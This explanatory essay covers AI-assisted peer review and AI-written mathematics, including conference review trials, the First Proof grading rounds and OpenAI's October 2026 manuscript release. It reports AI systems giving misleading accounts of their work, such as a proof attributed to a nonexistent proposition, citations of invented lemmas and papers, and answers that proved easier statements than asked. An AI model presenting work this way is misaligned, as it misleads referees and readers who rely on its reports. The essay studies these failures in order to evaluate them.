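In a trial by Thakkar and colleagues, 26.6% of reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Some reviewers chosen for feedback received none, mostly because their reviews were already good. Even if none of them revised, the rate for the whole chosen group was 22%, so the feedback did increase revisions. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though Thakkar and colleagues had picked these cases from reviewers who followed most of the advice. The feedback didn't significantly change acceptance rates, which were 32.3% with it and 30.8% without. Different papers could still have been accepted, so the trial shows that reviews became clearer but doesn't establish whether decisions became more accurate.

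AAAI, a large conference on AI, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and nearly tripled its committee to over 28,000 people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. The system finished in under a day and cost less than $1 a paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor. It examined each paper in five passes, which covered the problem and its framing, the presentation, the experiments, the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, and the significance. It could run code and search the literature. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

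In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine questions. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse than the human ones for dwelling on minor issues and making technical errors of their own. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance badly. These are the opinions of people who chose to reply, and only about 2,000 of the responses concerned AI reviews. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members.

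Biswas and colleagues ran a more objective test. They had an LLM insert 783 errors, one at a time, into papers that AAAI had accepted the year before, and counted how many the system reported. They compared the system with an LLM given a single prompt to review the paper.

| What the planted error affected | Found by a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
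| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Problem and framing | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system found about 50% more errors than the single request, so a conference's results will depend heavily on how it sets up its AI reviewer. Errors about significance were the hardest to find. The pass devoted to significance caught 53% of them, but the system left some of those out when it condensed its notes into the final review.

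Biswas and colleagues did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that complained about everything would score well on their test. Respondents' remarks about long reviews full of small points suggest that this is a real risk. The test also doesn't show how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have found. And errors written by an LLM may be easier for another LLM to find than mistakes that authors make themselves.

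ICML's trial dealt with mistakes that authors had actually made. In January 2026, Google offered authors a tool that commented on their papers before the submission deadline, and they used it on about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 35.4% of authors with theoretical work said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had led them to run new experiments.

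The tool's makers co-wrote this account, and only 869 people answered the survey. Authors with nothing to report had less reason to answer. If none of the authors who stayed silent had such a gap, and theorists replied at the same rate as everyone else, the true share would be about 7% of theoretical papers. That would still make a half-hour check worthwhile. The survey gives no false-alarm rate, but false alarms do less harm here than in a referee's report, because the author knows the proof better than anybody, can dismiss a mistaken objection quickly, and has a strong reason to take a correct one seriously.

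### Shared errors

Referees who rely on the same LLM tend to miss the same flaws, so each extra report adds less than it seems to. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of flaws and their misses have correlation *r* (0 if independent, 1 if identical), the share of flaws that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 20%, that share is 4% for independent reviewers and up to 20% for copies of one model. Most real pairs fall between these extremes, and when *r* is 0.5 the share is 12%.

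A weaker reviewer can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if it misses different flaws. If a model misses 20% of flaws, adding a person who misses half of all flaws, independently of the model, lowers the share that both miss to 10%. Adding a second model that also misses 20%, but often the same flaws as the first, lowers it only to 12%.

Jiang and colleagues' panel shows that adding more models can contribute little. In the batch of fabricated papers that drew the most warnings, o3 questioned the integrity of 50.6% of the papers, o4-mini 5.7% and GPT-4.1 8.0%. If the three had raised concerns independently, about 57% of the papers would have had at least one warning. The actual share was 51.7%, about one percentage point more than o3 alone, because the other two models questioned few papers, most of which o3 had already questioned.

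Jiang and colleagues also prove that averaging more reviewers makes a panel's score more reliable if the reviewers judge independently. The probability of a wrong decision then falls exponentially with the number of reviewers. But averaging removes only random error, not error that the models share. If polish raises every model's score, a larger panel will make the same mistake more consistently.

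Human and AI reviewers seem to miss different things. In the AAAI survey, 46.6% of committee members agreed that the AI review had raised a concern that a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. These figures reflect impressions rather than counted errors, but they suggest that it is good to combine a labelled AI review with independent human ones.

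At ICLR, the AI-written reviews replaced human ones. The conference received about four reviews per paper. If the 21% of reviews written by AI had been spread at random, about 61% of papers would have had at least one, and about a fifth would have had two or more. An area chair handling one of the papers with two or more would have had good reason to think its four reviews were independent, when two of them might have come from the same model.

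AI review can also be less useful to a conference when authors have already used it themselves. Emi points out that most authors will probably ask an LLM for a review before they submit. Suppose a model reliably finds 80% of flaws and always misses the same 20%. If an author fixes everything the model finds, the submitted paper will contain only flaws the model misses, and a conference that runs the same model will find nothing. The paper is still better than it was, but the conference can't count the clean report as a second check.

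### When an AI review adds checking

Emi cites the economist Alex Imas's argument that judging an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. If so, AI reviews can't reduce reviewers' work, because a person has to either redo the review or trust the machine. The argument is strong for verdicts, because an area chair who reads that a paper's contribution is "limited" learns very little until she has read the paper. It is much weaker for specific errors, because checking that a table contradicts the text takes a minute, while finding the contradiction may take an afternoon. The same holds for AI systems that read proofs, if they name the step that fails. So an AI review adds checking capacity when it identifies a problem that a person can confirm faster than she could have found it, and when somebody then confirms it.

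The computing for AAAI's AI reviews cost less than $23,000 in total, which is small compared with the time needed to read them. If three people had spent ten minutes each on every review, the reading would have taken about 11,500 hours. That is enough time to review about 1,900 papers at six hours each, Arbuzov and Mosbacker's estimate for NeurIPS. Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Those changes may have justified the reading time if they mostly corrected real mistakes. Otherwise, shorter reviews that reported only serious, checkable faults would have been a better use of time.

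Even a simple automatic check can leave people with a lot of work, as ICLR found when it screened papers for invented references. Its program looked up every reference in databases and on the web, but it raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it. This work was worthwhile because an invented reference is a definite fault that the conference could act on. With vaguer warnings, the same procedure would use up reviewers' time without settling whether a paper was at fault.

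When a reviewer submits an AI-written review instead of reading the paper herself, the conference loses a human judgement and gets only text in return. It may not notice, because a long, orderly review used to be a sign of quality. Emi found that the AI-written reviews at ICLR were longer than the human ones and considers much of the extra length filler, but authors have to answer all of it. AI-assisted reviews at Organization Science dealt less with data and covered fewer topics, which suggests that the same can happen at journals.

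NeurIPS set up a randomised trial for 2026. For each paper, a reviewer who has agreed to take part works without an LLM, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing how each was produced. The trial can show whether an LLM helps a person who is still doing the reviewing. But good writing can mislead area chairs, as it can mislead readers of papers, so they may rate a review highly even though it missed an error in the paper.

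## First Proof: mathematicians grade AI proofs

One false step invalidates a mathematical proof, even if the conclusion is true, whereas a machine-learning paper with one weak experiment may still be worth publishing. Mathematics is therefore a severe test for AI-written arguments and for the people who check them.

Mathematicians can't check every line of everything they read, so they have also judged competence by style. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Fields Medallist Terence Tao of UCLA says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things, "But AI has broken that signal." Journal editors have the same trouble with polished prose, but mathematicians who can't rely on style have to read line by line.

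The best record of what that reading involves comes from First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians started in February 2026. It has run three rounds so far, and its referees have explained in detail why they rejected AI-written proofs.

### Ten unpublished problems in February

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less but had not published the proofs. They posted the proofs online in encrypted form and gave everyone about a week to try the questions with AI. They set up no formal grading, and noted that only experts could judge the answers, since a question can have several correct proofs.

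In the organisers' tests, the best public models solved two of the ten problems. One of those answers, about a method for large numerical problems, was better than the problem author's solution, though its main idea was already in a paper that the model didn't cite. Outside groups that linked several LLMs together solved one more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted answers to all ten, using in-house systems. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the companies had at least partly solved as many as eight problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was impressed but said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

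When OpenAI's staff posted their proofs on February 14, they thought the one for problem 2 was probably correct. On February 20, they wrote in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis had convinced them it was wrong. Finding this out took up to six days for a problem that had a published solution and many interested mathematicians, and most new preprints have neither.

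The organisers' comments on the public models describe many kinds of error. Some answers proved an easier statement than the one in the question. Others cited lemmas (smaller results used as steps in a proof) that did not exist, and one cited an invented paper. Two answers to problem 7 relied on a false lemma about when a transformation must leave some point fixed. Shmuel Weinberger, who had set the problem, refuted the lemma by shifting the entire number line, which moves every point even though the lemma implies that one stays fixed. This counterexample is easy to follow, but it took an expert to suspect the lemma and think of it.

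Litt says the models also overstate results from the literature or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, found that they make mistakes no one who understood the terms would make. So a referee's experience with human mistakes is a poor guide to where an AI proof will fail.

### A wrong proof of a true theorem

Abouzaid's own question, problem 8, shows how such a proof fails. It concerns surfaces in four-dimensional space that are made of flat faces, a little like a cut gemstone, where each face meets a geometric condition called "Lagrangian". The question is whether one can always smooth such a surface while keeping to the condition if exactly four faces meet at every corner, and the answer is yes.

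The two best AI answers both claimed to prove this. They started well, using much the same argument as Abouzaid's to show that one can smooth the surface near any single corner. They then had to combine these local changes into a smoothing of the whole surface. One answer tried to choose regions around the corners that didn't overlap the regions around the edges. But every edge ends at a corner, so its region always overlaps the regions around its ends. Where they overlap, smoothing the corner and smoothing the edge both change the surface, and the answer didn't explain why the two changes should fit together. In the other answer, smoothing the corners changed the surface near the edges, so the method for smoothing edges no longer applied.

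The mistake is easy to see once pointed out. Abouzaid writes that he finally identified it "after a careful reading", in the third step of the main proof. He had known from the start that there must be a gap, because the answer included nothing on whether its choices at the corners and edges were compatible. He doesn't say how long the search took, but it was nine days at most, since the organisers ran the tests on February 4 and 5 and posted their comments on February 13. A referee who had not already proved the theorem would have had less idea where to look.

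Abouzaid thinks a lot of extra calculation could repair both proofs. Since the theorem is true, a grader who checked only the final answer would have marked both as correct.

### Thirty referees in June

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees, each of whom received modest research funding. Four systems each had 24 hours to answer ten new unpublished problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were "harnesses", programs that call existing models many times and have them check each other's work. The organisers gave each answer an animal name so that referees didn't know which system had written it, and assigned it to two or three experts in the subject.

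The referees met at Harvard for two days. A typical proof takes half a year or more to get through review, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, but much of that time is presumably waiting. Unlike most journal referees, First Proof's referees could also ask each other questions and, as their comments show, compare the answers with the human solutions.

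An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct proof could not fail for bad writing alone. The table counts the editors' final decisions.

| System | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
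| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Scientific American reports that ChatGPT solved four to five problems and ProofCouncil six to seven. The scores are ranges because some answers were close to the pass mark. ProofCouncil produced no answer to one problem after repeated errors on OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT, which ProofCouncil is built on, solved that problem by itself. Technical faults also spoiled some of Momus's runs.

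Abouzaid told the magazine that some systems ran up almost $1,000 in charges to get a wrong answer. The largest bill for a rejected answer, $951, was for ProofCouncil's attempt at a geometry problem set by Larry Guth of MIT. The answer made very clear that it did not prove the main result, so nobody was misled. ChatGPT's answer to the same problem cost $10 and was much more deceptive. It deduced the result from a theorem that was practically the one it had to prove, and credited that theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper exists but contains no such theorem.

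In all five of ChatGPT's failed answers, the decisive gap came where the answer relied on other people's work or on "standard arguments" instead of proving a step. The organisers say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error in its answer to problem 5, on a randomly changing system. ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions of total probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. OpenAI may have encouraged such answers by instructing the model not to return until it had a complete proof. Software that checks whether references exist, like the programs used on biomedical papers, would probably have passed most of these citations. Checking them properly means reading each source and comparing what it proves with what the answer needs.

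The referees' reports also support Tao's remark about style. ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 was generally lucid but left out the crucial step, and the referees rejected it. UCLA's answer to problem 7 was correct, but the referees agreed that it was too badly written to publish. They noticed that AI answers tended to explain routine steps at great length and hard ones only briefly, much like the misplaced emphasis Tao associates with bad mathematicians. But the answers to problem 7 did this too, and all four were correct. A referee can use misplaced emphasis to decide which passages to read first, but not to judge whether the proof is right.

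### What the grading cost

If all 30 referees worked both days, they spent 60 person-days on 39 answers, or about a day and a half on each. They passed 17, which works out to about three and a half days of expert time per accepted proof. ChatGPT's answers cost about $12 each to produce. ProofCouncil's averaged about $350, probably still less than the value of a day and a half of a mathematician's time. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

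A third round followed in October. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten new problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every answer it submitted. Citations had improved, but referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

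The organisers began deducting points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, points out that the score therefore reflects the burden of reading incorrect proofs. The survey also warns against pooling the June and October results, because the problems and the scoring both changed.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the grading scale as −1 to 1, with 0 for no answer. If a fully wrong answer loses as much as a fully right one gains, a system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold would still leave referees with many wrong proofs. For answering to be worthwhile only above 90%, the penalty would have to be nine times the reward. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right.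 Referees therefore had five fewer proofs to check, but the answers Siege did submit seemed no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, though the sample is small.

The scores show what the tested systems could do between February and early October 2026. AI has since solved famous open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October release in which OpenAI presented results on hundreds of open problems at once. The finding that grading takes a lot of expert time is more likely to last than the scores. Between June and October, the price of ten answers from OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36, but First Proof still needed 30 experts for two days, this time to grade at most 45 answers.

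Better AI checkers could reduce that work, and the referees' verdicts can be used to test them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned 16 of the June proofs into a test for AI graders. Since 13 of them were flawed, a grader that rejected everything would be right 81% of the time, so a useful grader also has to recognise the three correct proofs. An earlier experiment shows why this is difficult. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examined two proofs that Google's system had written for problem 7 in February, one valid and one with a "highly concealed, fatal error". A checker based on GPT-5.4 was easily distracted from that error, for instance by an assumption that specialists take for granted. The researchers shortened the text and stated the assumption explicitly to test whether the checker could find the real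 flaw. A journal could do this only if it already knew roughly where the flaw was.

### The Leiden Declaration

On June 2, eight days before the second round's results came out, a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University. The first threat it lists is that AI can produce "plausible but unreliable (or even incorrect) arguments" that are hard to tell from correct proofs. The group says this also applies to computer-checked proofs, because people can make mistakes when translating between ordinary mathematics and code. It also warns that pressure on reviewers puts the usual standards of correctness at risk. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, journal editors were already receiving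 more AI proofs than they could vet.

The declaration calls on authors to disclose the tools they used, cite earlier results precisely and, where feasible, supply a formal proof that a computer can check. It holds them responsible for every argument and citation. It suggests that mathematical organisations could require a human description of the central argument, or an outside review before submission. It also says results should appear in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only as support.

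The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people signed it. The union's vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that AI brings exciting opportunities but that human judgement must guide research. Some of the declaration's authors build AI systems for mathematics themselves, including Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, who worked on ProofCouncil.

Most of the recommendations on checking move work from referees to authors. That seems fair, because authors gain from publication and decide how much AI output to submit. Precise references would have exposed several of the June errors sooner. But a human-written description of the argument helps only if the author understands the proof, and an author who doesn't can have an LLM write the description. The declaration also doesn't say who would do the outside reviews it suggests. First Proof had to recruit and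 fund its referees, even though the problems were new and the project was well known.

Mathematicians who run the Erdős problems website, which tracks questions posed by Paul Erdős, had been receiving AI proofs for months before First Proof began. Just before the February solutions came out, Tao recommended the site's guidance on how to gain confidence in such proofs. He stressed the value of translating a proof into Lean, a proof-checking language. But he warned that passing Lean's check can be worthless if the code adds its own assumptions or states a subtly different theorem, especially if an AI wrote the code without supervision from a Lean expert.

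### Human proofs also contain errors

One reply to such worries is that mathematicians have always accepted some false proofs. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 to worldwide applause, and a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took him about a year to fix. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), arguing that what counts as a valid proof has always changed and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He was answering a separate declaration that 25 Fields Medallists published in September.

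In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) of the University of Guadalajara reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a calculation he had long had doubts about, from a paper he co-wrote in 2023. He himself checked only the papers that the AI flagged, so it may have missed errors in the others.

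Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, who leads the ProofCouncil team, gives larger numbers in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). They come from a search for counterexamples to claims in arXiv papers. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, about 6% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking, and another 30% had a minor one.

These figures show that publication has never guaranteed correctness. But neither they nor the June result, in which 22 of 39 answers failed, show that AI proofs are as safe as human ones. Authors had chosen to post the arXiv papers, while First Proof graded whatever the systems produced. A human proof also usually comes with an author who has spent weeks on it and can answer a referee's questions. Guth estimates that his geometry result took him about two weeks at a third of his working time. An AI proof may reach the referee before anyone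 has worked through it.

AI may already be helping to reduce human errors. Of 137 arXiv papers from August and September 2026, two (about 1.5%) had a major error, and the share with a minor error had fallen to 16%. Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which sometimes catches serious mistakes. The newer papers may also differ in other ways. A search for counterexamples can detect only false statements, so it would have missed both AI answers to Abouzaid's question, which failed to prove a true theorem.

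## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, claiming progress on 372 open problems. By comparison, First Proof's referees graded a few dozen AI-written answers at a time. The claims that people have checked most closely have held up, so the release tests whether a large number of arguments can overwhelm a community even if most of them are correct.

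### What OpenAI published

An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the manuscripts, which name no human authors. The company had begun training the model on August 28. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems and that its progress had surprised the company's mathematicians.

OpenAI's October 6 announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000 per result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the release covers about 9% of them. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the computing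 for all 4,000 cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and to have settled special cases of another 27%. It also said the main results of 300 manuscripts had formal proofs in Lean. That was about 42% of the 719 manuscripts left after three early withdrawals. Some reports put the share at about a third, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says about half of the results were unverified at release. These figures may be compatible, because OpenAI kept adding formal proofs and the share depends on what is counted. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 of the most prominent problems and initially classed 19 as having a formal proof of the main result. For five others, the Lean code covered only a companion result.

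### The first corrections

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and therefore a construction that the other two used. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

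Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the release, but the true share is probably higher, because hardly anyone had read much of the release in four days. If the 419 manuscripts without a formal proof of their main result had major errors as often as the older arXiv papers in Gehrunger's search, about 25 would have one. To find them, experts would have to read all 419. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per proof, that would take about 630 working days, or 25 for each error found. The reading would actually take longer, because some of the manuscripts run to 170 or 200 pages.

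OpenAI's low success rate also affects how far an unchecked paper can be trusted. If the model wrongly reported solving just 1% of the problems on which it failed, then with 4,000 attempts, about 37 of the 372 published results would be wrong, unless OpenAI caught them before publication. Lean would expose such mistakes in manuscripts with a formal proof, but most had none.

### How an error spreads

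The three withdrawals show that one mistake can invalidate several papers. The release's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem faces the same risk. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They did not know whether an algorithm could do this for solutions in fractions, and the answer from OpenAI's model is that none can.

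The proof starts by assuming that a program could answer every question about fractions, then uses that program to decide whether a whole-number solution exists. One part of the procedure searches for a solution, while another uses the program to check a growing list of tests about fractions. The search eventually finds a whole-number solution if there is one, and one of the tests eventually fails if there isn't. The procedure therefore always stops with the right answer. The 1970 theorem rules out such a procedure, so the program can't exist.

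This argument is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results in number theory from the same release. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed either result, and Xie lists no Lean proof for the Hilbert paper itself. A referee could therefore check all 62 pages, find no mistake, and still not know whether the theorem had been proved. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 86%, and at 90% each it would be 73%.

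Checking a paper that others depend on can also save work. A 199-page paper in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians could rule out only a narrowing region. Four other papers in the release cite it. Someone outside OpenAI has replicated its Lean proof, and the formal statement is nine lines long, so a mathematician can quickly compare it with the intended theorem. Checkers with little time should probably start with papers like this one, which support several others.

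### The record up to December

Later proofs have confirmed some of the best-known claims. The October 6 release included a proof, without Lean code, that Kakeya sets in four-dimensional space have dimension four. These sets contain a line segment in every direction, and the result limits how small they can be. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, including four, and Lean had checked the proof.

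The result on the zeta function also has stronger support now. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version, which imply everything the 199-page paper says about where the zeros can lie.

The evidence is thinner for less famous papers. The counts of withdrawals and repairs come from the first days, and later confirmations concern problems that many people care about. Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept adding papers to the repository. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) links to one from November 23 that proves VP≠VNP, a central conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computation. Anthropic had released its own proof earlier that day. Having a second proof is reassuring, but it gives readers another long argument to understand.

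### Five physicists and one theorem

OpenAI tried to arrange some of the checking of the results it announced on October 26 in advance. It described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand them. One of the results concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to prove that this theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", a smallest possible particle mass above zero. OpenAI's model proved that the theory is well defined. The mass gap was still open in late November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, November 2026).

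David Gross, a physicist at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, chaired a committee of five experts that checked the proof. Lean had already confirmed the logic, so the committee concentrated on the meaning of the formal theorem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say they compared the definitions and the problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal proof.

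The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and accepted the result. Without that work, physicists would have had a valid proof of a weaker statement than the one announced, and only a specialist could have noticed the difference.

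The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. Missing credit is unfair to the people who did that work, and it makes checking harder. A reader who knows which steps come from a published paper can compare them with the original and spend the remaining time on the new ones.

Douglas and colleagues kept the proof materials private while their committee assessed them, and other scientists objected. By November 25 the committee had assessed only OpenAI's first submission. That day it released everything else it had, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. Its five members still believe a short, fixed delay is useful because it lets a result appear with an account of what it establishes. They compare this to arXiv's practice of holding some papers for a few days. But they don't think the people who apply such a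 policy should also set it, and they want the physics community to discuss it first, ideally through a professional society.

Five leading specialists took up to a month to do all of this for one theorem, whose proof a computer had already checked. If each of the 372 problems in the October 6 release had a committee of five, mathematicians would have to fill 1,860 committee places.

### Proving a result again

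Other researchers checked the release's matrix multiplication result by proving it again. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. The October paper came with a Lean proof. It shows that a method this fast exists but, as Xie notes, does not give one explicitly.

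*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, November 2026) reports that outside researchers have re-proved the October result. In another paper in November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2.

The Lean proof had already shown that the October theorem was true. To prove it again, somebody had to work with the ideas behind it, which is better evidence of understanding than another successful run of the Lean program. But such work takes skilled people a lot of time, and they are likely to do it only for results as important as this one.

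### The advisory group's requests

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, among them Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, they decided to form an independent group instead and invited the others to join. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members take no money from AI companies and have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical and legal support.

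AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before the October release. They start from the traditional rule that authors should understand their paper, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. The group wants a mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated result to post it, submit it to a journal and give talks on it, as with any other paper. The requests in the table mainly concern results that nobody understands yet. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a commentary on The Verge's reporting, lists several of these requests that OpenAI did not meet.

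| What AGMAI asked of AI companies | What OpenAI did on October 6 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, saying that such tests help it develop research tools |
| Name the model | Called it only an "internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Did so for ten results, according to Leech and colleagues, or for none, according to Signal Desk |
| Summarise the model's reasoning | Did so for ten results |
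| State the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Gave the total of about 4,000 but no full list |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on the code-sharing site GitHub while it looked for alternatives |
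| Supply formal proofs as far as possible | Did so for about 42% of the manuscripts |
| Pay for work on human understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Some of these requests would help the people checking the results. Prompts show how much a human contributed, for example by suggesting a method, and failed attempts show how selective the published list is. The group also wanted companies to use their own models to search for earlier work and to rewrite each proof in the usual style, with a clear introduction and precise statements, before mathematicians read it. That seems reasonable, since a company can do much of this with little human effort, while every reader of a bad draft has to struggle through it.

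The request to stop testing is harder to reconcile with the rest. AGMAI also wants companies with significant results to release them as soon as possible, and a company that does so after solving hundreds of problems will release hundreds of papers together. Signal Desk would prefer fewer at a time. Spreading them out would give readers more time, but other mathematicians might then spend months on problems that a company had privately solved. The objections to the Yang–Mills committee's secrecy suggest that many scientists would also resent the wait.

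### Praise, anger and mixed feelings

Many mathematicians were amazed by the results. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved the new result on the zeta function would get "an instant Fields Medal". Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed responses in the first days after the release. Tim Santens had thought the same result "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory, his own field, and found almost all of the field's major open problems on the list.

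*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in early December 2026, supports the view that something historic has happened. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for one year was four. The count includes AI results beyond OpenAI's October release.

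Djbinder also tested whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier to check than general proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report a similar share for the October release, 78 of 372. Mathematicians therefore can't expect to verify most of these results by checking a single example.

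The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release the next day as "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship (AHM, 2026). It denied that the release advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of invoking AGMAI's authority while ignoring the group's central request. That criticism has some merit, since OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice but kept testing unreleased models. The claim that the release doesn't advance mathematics is much harder to defend, given the theorems verified in Lean, unless only human understanding counts as progress.

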